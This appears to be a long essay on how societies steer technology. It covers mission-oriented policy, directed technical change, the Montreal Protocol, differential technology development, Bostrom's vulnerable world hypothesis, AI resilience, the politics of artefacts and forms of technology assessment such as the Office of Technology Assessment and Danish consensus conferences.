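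The European Union adopted five missions in 2021, and their targets show how unevenly the method works. The cities mission specifies a number of cities and a deadline. The cancer mission aims to improve the lives of more than three million people by 2030, which would be hard to check because almost any useful programme improves somebody's life. In 2022 the Commission chose 112 cities to lead the way to climate neutrality, and by May 2025 it had given its label of approval to the plans of 92. The labels show progress in planning but are little evidence yet of lower emissions. A mayor can buy electric buses, but most of a city's emissions come from homes, vehicles and businesses that the mayor doesn't own. The Commission's 2023 review found that the missions had so far drawn too little money from outside the EU's research budget, which is much too small to make a hundred cities climate-neutral.

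In July 2025 the European Commission proposed that its next research programme, starting in 2028, should also support "moonshots". They include cleaner water, but also a larger particle collider at CERN, fusion power, quantum computers and clean aircraft. Most are engineering projects whose success people could recognise immediately, and few require agreement on how people in a city should live.

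## Speeding up some technologies and slowing down others

A mission needs somebody to choose a goal and pay for the work. Governments can also influence invention less directly, by making one kind of research more profitable than another and letting inventors decide what to try. In 1932 the economist John Hicks suggested that when something such as labour or fuel becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists now use the term "directed technical change" for the wider subject of how incentives affect what people invent.

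### Why a temporary subsidy can have lasting effects

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built a model economy with a clean sector and a dirty one, whose pollution can ruin the environment for good. Every year scientists choose which sector's machines to improve, and they go where they expect more profit. The expected profit from clean research, divided by the expected profit from dirty research, is

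(ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1 − α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

Here η is the chance that a project succeeds, *p* is the price of a sector's product, *L* is the number of workers who use its machines, and *A* is the productivity that earlier research has given those machines. The constant α measures how much machines contribute to production. A higher price draws research towards the backward sector, whose product is scarcer. A larger market and more past knowledge draw it towards the advanced sector, and these effects outweigh the effect of price if the two products can easily replace each other. Dirty technology starts ahead, so scientists keep improving it until the environment collapses.

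Once prices and employment have adjusted, the profit ratio depends mainly on Ac/Ad raised to the power (1 − α)(ε − 1), where ε measures how easily one product replaces the other. If α is 1/3 and ε is 4, the power is 2. Suppose also that research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors and that clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones. Clean research then earns about a quarter as much as dirty research, so a subsidy has to make it slightly more than four times as profitable before all the scientists switch. If they then improve clean machines by 5 per cent a year, clean machines overtake dirty ones within 15 years. The government can then end the subsidy, because clean research has become more profitable. The policy deliberately uses a process much like the lock-in Arthur described.

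If the government instead waits ten years while dirty machines improve at the same rate, the subsidy has to make clean research about eleven times as profitable and last for 25 years. After the delayed switch, the economy also needs eight years to grow as much as it would have grown in one year with dirty technology, compared with four years after an immediate switch.

The hopeful result requires ε to be at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 in this example, and the environment to still be in good enough condition. If the products replace each other less easily than that, progress in the clean sector makes the whole economy richer and people keep buying more of the dirty product, so the policy has to be permanent. If each product is useful only alongside the other, the only way to avoid disaster is for the economy to stop growing. Acemoglu and colleagues think energy is probably a hopeful case, because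 wind power does the same work as coal power if people can store and transport it. They recommend a carbon tax alongside the research subsidy. The tax reduces today's pollution, but a tax high enough to redirect research as well would do needless economic damage.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested these ideas on the car industry. They followed 3,412 patent holders, most of them companies, from 1986 to 2005. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they included only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States.

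Fuel taxes changed at different times in different countries, and firms sell in different places, so the study could calculate a separate fuel price for each firm. It weighted each country's price by the number of patents the firm had filed there, adjusted for the size of the country's economy. If a firm had filed twenty patents in the United States and ten in Germany, for example, the American price got twice the weight of the German one before the adjustment. The study counted only patents filed between 1965 and 1985, so that later inventions could not affect the weights.

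A firm took out about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones when the fuel price it faced was 10 per cent higher. A firm with a 10 per cent larger stock of dirty patents went on to produce about 5.6 per cent more dirty patents but only 1.4 per cent more clean ones. Firms also patented more clean inventions if their researchers worked in countries where other firms were doing so. Public spending on clean transport research made no detectable difference, which surprised Aghion and colleagues because the theory supports such subsidies.

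This is fairly good evidence that fuel prices cause firms to redirect their research. The study compares firms in the same year and allows for lasting differences between them, so neither a worldwide oil scare nor Toyota's long-standing inventiveness can explain the result. Another possible explanation, that governments raised fuel taxes just as their voters were becoming keener on clean cars, is harder to rule out. More clean patents also need not mean more clean cars on the road. Clean patents rose from about 10 per cent of the number of dirty ones in the 1980s to 60 per cent in 2005, when hardly anyone drove an electric car.

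### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998, because these gases were destroying the ozone layer. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join the agreement, and threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs. Production and use fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

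Some people think the agreement succeeded because it required little. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont, the largest producer, identified a replacement called HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. If firms already had good substitutes, governments were agreeing to something that would have happened anyway.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. It compared them with 28 industrial chemicals that were unrelated to ozone and whose patent counts had followed a similar trend before 1987. From 1988 to 1992, the average substitute was mentioned in 21 more patents a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400 per cent over the earlier average of 5.4. Articles increased by more than 500 per cent.

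These figures are probably too high, because the method counted many patents more than once: 40 per cent of those that mentioned a substitute named more than one chemical. Dugoua also treated all 14 substitutes as a single chemical and compared it with a weighted combination of other chemicals that had matched its earlier history. This method still gave large increases, of about 135 per cent in patents and 177 per cent in articles.

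She also looked for signs that firms had been hiding finished inventions. If they had been, patents would have jumped in the months after the agreement, because rivals were working on the same chemicals and anyone with a secret process had good reason to patent it once the agreement made it valuable. Patents instead rose gradually over several years. Chemists had known many of these molecules since the 1930s, but not whether they were toxic, how to make them cheaply, or how to adapt refrigerators and factories to them. Firms had begun working on these problems in the late 1970s and stopped around 1981, when they estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no regulation coming.

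Public alarm is another possible cause, since scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 and traced it to CFCs in March 1988. Consumer concern cannot be the whole explanation, because patents also increased for six substitutes that consumers never encountered. But the same discoveries may have convinced companies that national bans were coming with or without a treaty. She also cannot separate the agreement's effect from the effects of the national laws and amendments that followed, so her estimates cover them all.

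The 1987 targets were modest because nobody knew how to replace CFCs completely at a reasonable cost. As firms learned how, governments agreed to a full phase-out, in amendments signed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992. Barnett and colleagues defend the rule that people can give up a technology only if they have a good substitute. The CFC case changes what this rule means, since the substitutes became good partly because governments had started to restrict CFCs. The control that governments had in practice over the first half of the problem helped them gain control over the rest.

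### Why solar panels became cheap

Drago's example of subsidised renewable energy raises the question of what actually made it cheap. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, examined why the cost of solar panels fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 prices. They wrote an equation for the cost of a panel in terms of its materials, its efficiency and the size of the factory, and used it to calculate how much each change had saved. Their data on silicon, once the largest expense, give an idea of the method:

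| | 1980 | 2012 | Silicon cost per watt divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of silicon per kilogram | $126 | $26 | 4.8 |
| Silicon layer needed, including waste | 2.5 mm | 0.4 mm | 6.3 |
| Sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 15.2% | 1.9 |
| Output without faults | 75% | 95% | 1.3 |

Together these changes cut the silicon cost of one watt from about $12 to about 17 cents. Because their effects multiply, the saving from each change depends on the others. Halving the amount of silicon would have saved $6 a watt in 1980 but only 8 cents in 2012. Kavlak and colleagues therefore designed their method to divide up the savings from changes that happened at the same time. They found that efficiency contributed the most, almost 25 per cent of the fall in total cost.

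They then traced the technical changes to broader causes. Public and private research mattered most over the whole period, but after 2001 the savings from larger factories were nearly as important. They concluded that policies to expand the market had contributed a great deal, because growing sales gave companies a reason to do research and build larger factories.

The equation is good evidence of how panels became cheaper, but weaker evidence of why. Aghion and Dugoua compared inventions that a policy affected with others that it affected less, but this study has no unsubsidized solar industry to compare with the subsidized one. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the method overlooks chance combinations of people and events, and that panels would probably still be expensive without them.

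A later study by the MIT group suggests that research is also hard to direct because useful ideas can come from other sectors. It identified 81 innovations that had affected the cost of solar systems since 1970, and most came from outside the solar sector, according to pv magazine. The basic model of clean and dirty research assumes that each sector builds only on its own past. If solar companies mostly borrowed ideas from other sectors, a government that funded only solar research would have missed many important ideas, while a larger market gave companies a reason to look for them anywhere.

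### Putting protection first

All these policies try to replace a harmful technology with a cleaner one. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Bostrom proposed a broader approach that he called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Even if his completion conjecture is true, the order in which people gain new capabilities may determine whether they survive.

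Jonas Sandbrink, Dafoe and three colleagues turned this into advice for research funders and regulators in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology less likely to do harm, as a containment building does for a reactor. A defensive technology protects people from it, as a vaccine does from an engineered virus. A substitute, such as a solar panel, provides the same benefit with less danger.

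Suppose that in ten years small laboratories will be able to make a deadly airborne virus, and that in fifteen years most buildings will have lamps and filters that remove viruses from indoor air. In each year between those dates, there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody releases a virus and causes a disaster. For simplicity, assume the lamps and filters remove the danger completely after that.

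| Policy | Virus possible | Protection ready | Unprotected years | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Delay all research by five years | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Speed up protection by three years | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Also delay the virus by two years | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 | 0% |

Slowing down all research equally postpones the dangerous period without shortening it. Changing the order in which the two technologies arrive is a much smaller change, and it removes the dangerous period. To do this, people need to control when a technology is invented, which they do seem able to do when few others are working on the problem, but they don't need to prevent its invention forever.

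Whether inventions can be reordered like this depends on which earlier inventions each one requires. Drago writes that "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields", and argues that defences against computer attacks need not come after the attacks. He also thinks harmful technologies create "countermarkets", because people will pay for protection from them. This is true of harms that people notice and can pay to avoid individually. But few people will buy a filter against a virus that does not exist yet, and a filter in one office also protects visitors who paid nothing for it, so there is a clear case for public funding.

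### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed his own version in a November 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, in four areas: protection against physical force and disaster, against disease, against computer attacks, and against deception.

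Buterin's political argument is that societies in which defence is easy can remain free without a powerful central authority. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped its self-governing cantons to keep out larger neighbours. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them. Buterin therefore preferred to fund defensive technologies rather than give someone the power to decide which inventions are too dangerous. But in January 2025 he wrote that if AI required stronger measures, he would favour having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

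Some defences also help attackers. This dual use is a reason to choose carefully among protective technologies, but not a reason to reject them all. A country that could shoot down every incoming missile could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason. People can also learn from vaccine research how viruses become more dangerous. Indoor air filters are a better choice by this standard, because it is hard to see how anyone could use them to attack.

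It is also hard to know in advance which technologies will protect people. CFCs were introduced as a safer replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. Some of the chemicals that later replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. A kilogram of HFC-134a warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide over a century, and in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs. Each replacement solved one problem but caused another that was less obvious. People did correct these mistakes, but with CFCs it took about sixty years, so it seems wise to fund several kinds of protection and keep measuring their effects.

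Rivals who refuse to join mainly hinder efforts to slow a technology down. In the virus example, one rich foundation could speed up the lamps and filters alone, but every capable laboratory would have to accept the delay. A protective technology can also spread without an agreement once it is cheap. In a two-country version of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in the rich North alone may prevent an environmental disaster if clean and dirty products are close enough substitutes. The Montreal agreement also made it costly to stay out. Neither approach works well against a rival who wants a technology because it is dangerous, as an army might. A harmless substitute would not serve that army's purpose, so the others must hope that their defences are ready in time.

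### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A defence may not be ready in time, or may not be possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but they have not been especially careful, and they cannot put a ball back.

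He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through some metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have known beforehand that this was impossible. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 potential bombers, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight.

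Bostrom also considers dangers that involve no malice by individuals. Two states might each have weapons that favour whoever strikes first, or millions of people might profit from activities that together ruin the climate much faster than carbon dioxide does. He argues that present arrangements could not cope, because governments cannot prevent nearly every crime, no authority can reliably restrain states, and people have widely varying motives. He calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition". The argument goes roughly as follows:

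1. If technological development continues, people will probably draw a black ball at some point.
2. They cannot reliably recognise black balls beforehand or agree not to draw them.
3. Changing everybody's motives is not feasible.
4. Only extremely effective policing and strong global governance would then give general protection.
5. There is therefore some reason to develop the capacity for both.

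Bostrom imagines an extreme form of preventive policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He guesses that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not recommend building it now, and he does not claim to have proved that anyone could invent a technology that would, by default, destroy civilization. He also thinks differential technological development could help, by postponing dangerous discoveries and preparing defences.

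The obvious objection is that an authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could itself be catastrophic. In a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments have weakened partly because their subjects and leaders could compare them with freer and richer countries. Under a world government, no such comparison would be possible. He guessed that a totalitarian world state had a 0.1 per cent chance of arising within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years if the number of independent countries did not fall, and a 25 per cent chance if it fell to one. Nobody can check these figures, but he seems right that a single world government would raise the risk. Constant surveillance would make it very hard to organise against a bad government, and people would have nowhere to escape to.

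Bostrom acknowledges this danger, and regards even an unused capacity for total surveillance as a risk. So both sides accept that each course could end in permanent disaster, and they disagree mainly about the odds. The case for the freedom tag depends mainly on the premise that policing must cover everyone. This would be true of a weapon made from glass and common metal, but nobody has yet found that kind of technology. Most dangerous technologies known so far need something that is easier to watch, such as enriched uranium or made-to-order DNA, and governments can control these without watching the whole population.

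A world authority would also give humanity the decision-making procedure it lacks, but people might not gain any control from it. If a ruler whom nobody could remove decided which technologies existed, everyone else would have even less say over technology than they have now.

### Making institutions and societies more resilient

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for putting more effort into what happens after an invention. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They therefore want to reform institutions and make societies more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm.

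Kapoor and colleagues chart the main responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Those who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism, and they find it both among the heads of AI companies and among critics who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Those who take only the obstacles seriously want technology to fit existing professions and rules, and may resist it even where it would help, as with self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

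In medicine, for example, clinical trials take years however quickly a computer finds new drugs, so sceptics doubt that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but they also ask which parts of a trial researchers could safely replace with computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change. People debating invention tend to neglect this kind of control. A regulator can change how a country tests drugs without affecting which drugs anyone discovers.

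They also expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on keeping those models from everyone who might misuse them. They favour many defences and call resilience the most neglected. For example, a hospital that can treat patients using paper records will suffer less from an attack on its computers, whoever carries it out and whatever software they use. Like Buterin's filters, this kind of preparation needs no agreement with rivals and no forecast of which attack will come.

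How much time institutions have to adapt depends partly on how soon AI can automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to test it repeatedly. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does such research and how well it does tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has advanced rapidly. Institutions would have less time to adapt if that gap closed.

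Resilience is also of limited use against the disasters Bostrom has in mind, because a society can recover only from a harm it survives. But he defines a black ball as a technology that destroys civilisation by default, and the default depends partly on how prepared people are. An engineered virus that would destroy a country with crowded, badly ventilated buildings and slow vaccine approval might cause only a severe epidemic in a country that had improved both. No comparable preparation would protect a city from a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home.

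## Early assessment and public decisions about technology

Even within one organization, some people can control a technology while others cannot. A hospital manager who chooses a new system for patient records decides what it will do, but the nurses who fill in its forms and the patients whose treatment depends on those forms may have no say. To them, the system can look like the autonomous technology Ellul described, even though the manager could have it changed.

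### Winner on the politics of artefacts

Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that people can settle a dispute over power by the way they build something. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them, so he no longer needed the skilled moulders who had organised the local union. He abandoned the machines after three years, and by then the union was gone.

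Nobody has to intend such a result. Architects who put steps at the entrance of a public building shut out people in wheelchairs, usually without having thought about them. Winner's main example is the tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine saved growers five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs through decisions in which farmworkers took no part.

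Winner also considered the stronger claim that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. Friedrich Engels had argued in 1872 that a cotton mill would need strict discipline even if the workers owned it, because everyone has to keep pace with the steam engine. Winner thought the atom bomb was the clearest case, since only a rigid chain of command can keep it safe. Solar power, by contrast, may suit a decentralised democracy without requiring one.

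He is surely right about the people who guard the bomb, but either an elected president or a dictator can head their chain of command. Similarly, a railway needs somebody to stop two trains from using the same track at once, but it doesn't follow that shareholders must appoint that person.

### The dispute over the low bridges

Winner's most famous example is also his most doubtful. About two hundred bridges over the parkways of Long island, near New York, are unusually low. Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's road and park building for decades, began building these parkways in the 1920s. Winner repeated Robert Caro's claim, from a 1974 biography of Moses, that Moses deliberately kept the bridges too low for buses. This would make it hard for poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, to reach his new park at Jones Beach.

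In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) found that the story rested on two interviews that Caro conducted decades after the event, one of them with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. Park authorities across the United States banned buses and lorries from almost all parkways anyway, and taller bridges would have cost much more. People without cars could also reach Long Island's beaches by other routes. History News Network's *Fact Check* reports that the historian Kenneth Jackson rejects the story because the landscape architect in charge of the bridges told him that cost had determined their height.

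The planning historian Thomas Campanella had doubts too, until he measured the bridges. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, quotes his comparison of twenty original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with twenty on three other parkways of the period:

| Parkway | Average clearance |
|---|---|
| Southern State (Moses) | 2.73 m |
| Bronx River | 2.94 m |
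| Hutchinson River | 3.08 m |
| Saw Mill River | 3.13 m |

Campanella concluded that Shapiro had told the truth. The figures do show that Moses built lower than his colleagues. But Winner gives the height of a bus as twelve feet, or 3.66 metres, and a bus that tall would not have fitted under the average bridge on any of the four roads. So building lower could have mattered only for smaller buses. Campanella also found that Moses had planned bus stops at another of his beaches, Jacob Riis Park.

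If the rules already kept buses out, Moses had no obvious need for low bridges. In an interview quoted in the blog post *Friday, December 2, 2022* (2022), Caro recalls Shapiro saying that Moses had got a law passed against buses as well, but that a later government could change a law and would find it hard to tear down a bridge.

Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. Latour, a French sociologist, thought it was always difficult to work out a designer's intention from a design. For example, Parisian architects built back stairs to keep servants apart from their employers and never expected students to use them. The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper treated the bridge story as an urban legend that nobody can settle. Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999) that he had never offered his own version as the final one.

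Moses's motive matters a great deal for judging him, but much less for deciding who had control. A family without a car could not take the parkway and had no part in the decisions that kept them off it, whether those concerned a bridge, a by-law or a budget.

### Feenberg's technical code

Most design decisions are less dramatic than this, and people soon forget that anyone made them. Feenberg uses the term "technical code" for the standards that such decisions build into ordinary products. The commentary *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?* explains that this code contains established experts' judgement of what is relevant to designing a given kind of product, and therefore of whose interests count.

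His example is the steamboat boiler, which often burst in early nineteenth-century America. Philadelphia consulted experts after several deadly accidents in 1816, and in 1837 the Franklin Institute sent Congress detailed recommendations. Owners objected to the cost, and Congress passed no effective law until 1852. By then about 5,000 people had died in steamboat accidents. The accident rate fell sharply once the law required changes such as thicker walls and safety valves.

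Engineers could build boilers with thick or thin walls, so the choice depended on how much risk passengers should bear to save owners money. Once the code was in force, builders treated thick walls as part of what a boiler is. Feenberg infers that a higher standard redefines the object rather than adding a price for safety. This goes too far, because thicker iron costs more even when it is standard. But he is right that people stop arguing about the standard, and that later users don't know anyone had to decide on it.

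In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg also explains why such codes tend to favour owners. Managers have "operational autonomy", meaning they can choose among workable designs without answering to the people who will live with the result. This freedom let the directors of Lucas Aerospace turn down their workers' plan. Managers may choose on rational grounds, but other designs would look just as rational to somebody in the workers' position. Soviet factories were no more democratic, which might suggest that modern machinery requires bosses. Feenberg answers that the Soviet Union imported its machines and management methods from the West. That is part of the explanation, but Soviet leaders also had their own reasons for wanting obedient workers.

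In *Critical Theory of Technology*, Feenberg complains that people who think technology is neutral and people who condemn it share a "take it or leave it" attitude. Both groups discuss how much technology to accept but neglect whether it could be designed differently.

### Technology assessment in the US Congress

Boiler makers changed their designs only after thousands of deaths. Early assessment is meant to ease Collingridge's dilemma by finding such problems while a technology is still easy to change. But it can improve people's understanding of a technology without changing what engineers build, and this failure is easy to miss. To show that an assessment did more than improve discussion, an evaluator needs evidence that a design, a rule or a release date would otherwise have been different.

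The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. It had a staff of about 200, two-thirds of them researchers. Its work followed a regular course, the later steps of which appear in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*:

1. A congressional committee asked for a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided whether to approve it.
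2. Staff gathered evidence with the help of outside contractors and an advisory panel, which included experts, companies and other interested groups.
3. They drafted a report, revised it after internal and external review, and sent it to the director and the board for approval.
4. The office published the report, which usually set out several policy options without recommending one.
5. Staff briefed members of Congress, who decided whether to act.

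The Office of Technology Assessment had two purposes that fit together poorly. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, finds that the idea of technology assessment came from a wish to limit environmental damage, but that Congress mainly wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, the office's second director, Russell Peterson, annoyed the board by trying to set a broad agenda of his own, and he lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests, which avoided conflict with the board but was a poor way to discover problems that no politician had noticed yet.

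Reports by the Office of Technology Assessment sometimes came before a change in the law. In 1983 the office found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them. Unions and civil liberties groups had wanted such a ban for years, so the report was probably one of several influences. Lie detectors had also been in use for decades by then. It is harder to show that a warning about a new technology was effective, because the harm it helps prevent never appears.

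Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, after a new Republican majority promised to cut spending. By then it had produced about 750 publications, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020). Another congressional agency, the Government Accountability Office, took over some of this work but completed only 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, when it set up a larger science office.

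### Designers' workshops and citizens' panels

In the 1980s Dutch researchers began to argue that assessment reports reach legislators too late and hardly ever reach engineers. Their alternative, constructive technology assessment, is meant to influence the design itself. Organisers first find out who is developing a technology and who will use it, regulate it or suffer from it. They write scenarios of how these groups might react to one another, then bring the groups together in workshops to discuss the scenarios. The developers take the results back to their project, and the organisers can repeat the process as the design advances.

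Participants in such workshops, many of them on nanotechnology, have often said that they learned how other groups saw the subject. There is much less evidence that the workshops changed the devices themselves. Johan Schot and Arie Rip, who described the approach in a 1997 article, also included a blunter method called technology forcing, in which a government sets a standard that existing products cannot meet. American smog limits, for example, led carmakers to fit catalytic converters. The hardware clearly changed in that case, but the carmakers were obeying a law.

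The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, turned to people with no special knowledge. It borrowed the consensus conference from American medicine, where panels of experts had used it to agree on treatments, and held its first in 1987, on genetic engineering. The usual procedure was:

1. The board chose a subject that politicians would soon have to deal with, and looked for volunteers from the general public.
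2. It picked about fifteen of them, who differed in age, sex, education, occupation and home region.
3. The panel spent two weekends studying the subject, wrote the questions it wanted answered and helped to choose the experts.
4. The experts answered these questions at a public meeting of three or four days, and the panel cross-examined them.
5. The panel wrote a report on what its members agreed about. The experts could correct factual mistakes in it but not opinions.
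6. The board sent the report to parliament and the press.

Some of these conferences seem to have influenced policy. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of the method, credited the early ones with leading the Danish parliament to exclude genetically modified animals from its first biotechnology research programme, limit the use of genetic tests by employers and insurers, and allow food irradiation only for dry spices. However, Denmark had passed a strict law on genetic engineering in 1986, before any panel met, so its politicians may have needed little persuading. Simon Joss studied the conferences' effect on the Danish parliament in the 1990s and found that members knew about and valued them, but that the conferences' influence was mostly indirect.

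Consensus conferences had less influence where no parliament was expecting their conclusions. Sclove's institute and several partners organised the first American one, on telecommunications, in 1997. The political scientist David Guston studied its effects and found that participants had learned a lot, but he found no effect on policy. Even in Denmark, the board depended on politicians' goodwill. It lost its state funding in 2011 and carried on as an independent foundation.

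### Responsible innovation and the balloon that stayed on the ground

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten combined several of these ideas in a 2013 framework for responsible innovation, which has four parts. *Anticipation* means asking what could happen if a project succeeds, as well as if it fails. *Reflexivity* means that researchers examine their own assumptions and interests. *Inclusion* means involving the public and the people affected. *Responsiveness* means changing the project in response to what the other three reveal.

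They developed the framework partly through a British project called SPICE, which studied whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth. The engineers wanted to float a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump a little water up a hose to it. The water was harmless, but a working system would spray particles from about twenty kilometres up. The research councils that paid for the project therefore asked an independent panel to review the test in June 2011. The panel was satisfied that the test was safe and legal, but it wanted more work on how the team would explain the test, what the technique might lead to, and what the public thought of it.

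The councils postponed the test that September, and dozens of campaign groups called for its cancellation. It then emerged that two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar equipment. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test in May 2012. He cited the patent and the lack of rules for geoengineering experiments.

The SPICE balloon test is the best-known case in which such a review was followed by a different technical outcome. Without the review, the balloon would probably have flown in 2011. The wider public did not stop the test. In discussions that researchers held in three cities, almost all participants were willing to let it go ahead, although few felt comfortable with the idea of spraying the stratosphere. The review delayed the flight long enough for the patent and the campaigners to influence the outcome. The rest of SPICE continued indoors,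 and in 2025 another British agency, ARIA, agreed to fund several small outdoor tests under an oversight committee.

Erik Fisher, a social scientist, looked for smaller changes at an earlier stage. Starting in 2003, he spent nearly three years with a University of Colorado engineering laboratory that worked on nanotechnology. He met regularly with the researchers to discuss their decisions as they made them. For each one, he asked what problem or opportunity they saw, what they were considering, what else they could do, and what might follow. He later coordinated a project that placed doctoral students in about twenty laboratories in several countries.

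Researchers in these laboratories reported that the conversations had changed how they handled safety and waste, and in some cases which materials or experiments they tried. These changes to technical work cost little, and the researchers were happy to make them. The social scientists could improve decisions by asking good questions, but they had no power to overrule the researchers. The laboratories had also agreed to take part, and the social scientists were judging the effects of their own visits. Nobody has shown that any product reached the public in a different form as a result.

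### Users who changed the system

Feenberg puts more hope in people who disrupt a technical system from within. In the early 1980s the French telephone company began giving customers a small terminal, the Minitel, for looking up information. Users soon started using the network for anonymous chat, often to find companionship or sex, and its engineers had not planned for this.

His other, more serious example is AIDS activism. In the 1980s AIDS had no effective treatment, and medical rules allowed few patients into trials of new drugs, largely to protect them. Gay men had organised politically before the disease appeared, so patients could act together. They demanded access to experimental drugs and a say in how researchers ran the trials, and by the early 1990s they had won much of both. American regulators let some patients take promising drugs outside the trials, and activists joined the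 committees that planned the trials.

Feenberg argues that some groups accept technical knowledge but make experts apply it to needs that the original designers ignored. He calls this "democratic rationalization". He thinks a clever redesign can often satisfy both sides, as when an electric car suits both commuters and environmentalists.

The French users had less control than it seems. The telephone company charged by the minute, so it earned money from every conversation and had good reason to allow them. If chat had lost money, the company could have ended it. AIDS patients are the better example of user control because they changed the rules despite resistance. But they needed an existing movement, years of work and an emergency, and most people who dislike a technology have none of these.

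### Expertise, delay, capture and rivals abroad

Feenberg argues that the public can challenge a technology without understanding it, because lay people can notice a problem and leave the solution to experts. In Flint, Michigan, residents saw and smelled that something was wrong with their tap water, and a scientist who tested it for them found lead. Feenberg admits that campaigns against vaccination have done harm, and says that public challenges must uncover real problems that someone can solve. This condition is sensible, but often nobody can tell beforehand which challenges will meet it. AIDS activists learned the science thoroughly, but many early campaigners wanted the drug AZT for everyone as soon as possible. In 1993 a large British and French trial found that people without symptoms did not live longer if they took it early.

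Delaying regulation can do harm, and so can delaying a technology. Feenberg concedes that the public almost always acts after a technology has been released, and with steamboat boilers this meant roughly 140 deaths a year for 36 years. But each month of consultation about a useful drug or a safer car also harms people it would have helped. Some people therefore favour "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try any new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and that society can deal with problems later. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) traces this view to Vinton Cerf of Google. It is reasonable for a telephone app, which its maker can withdraw overnight, but not for anything that will be expensive to remove by the time the harm is clear.

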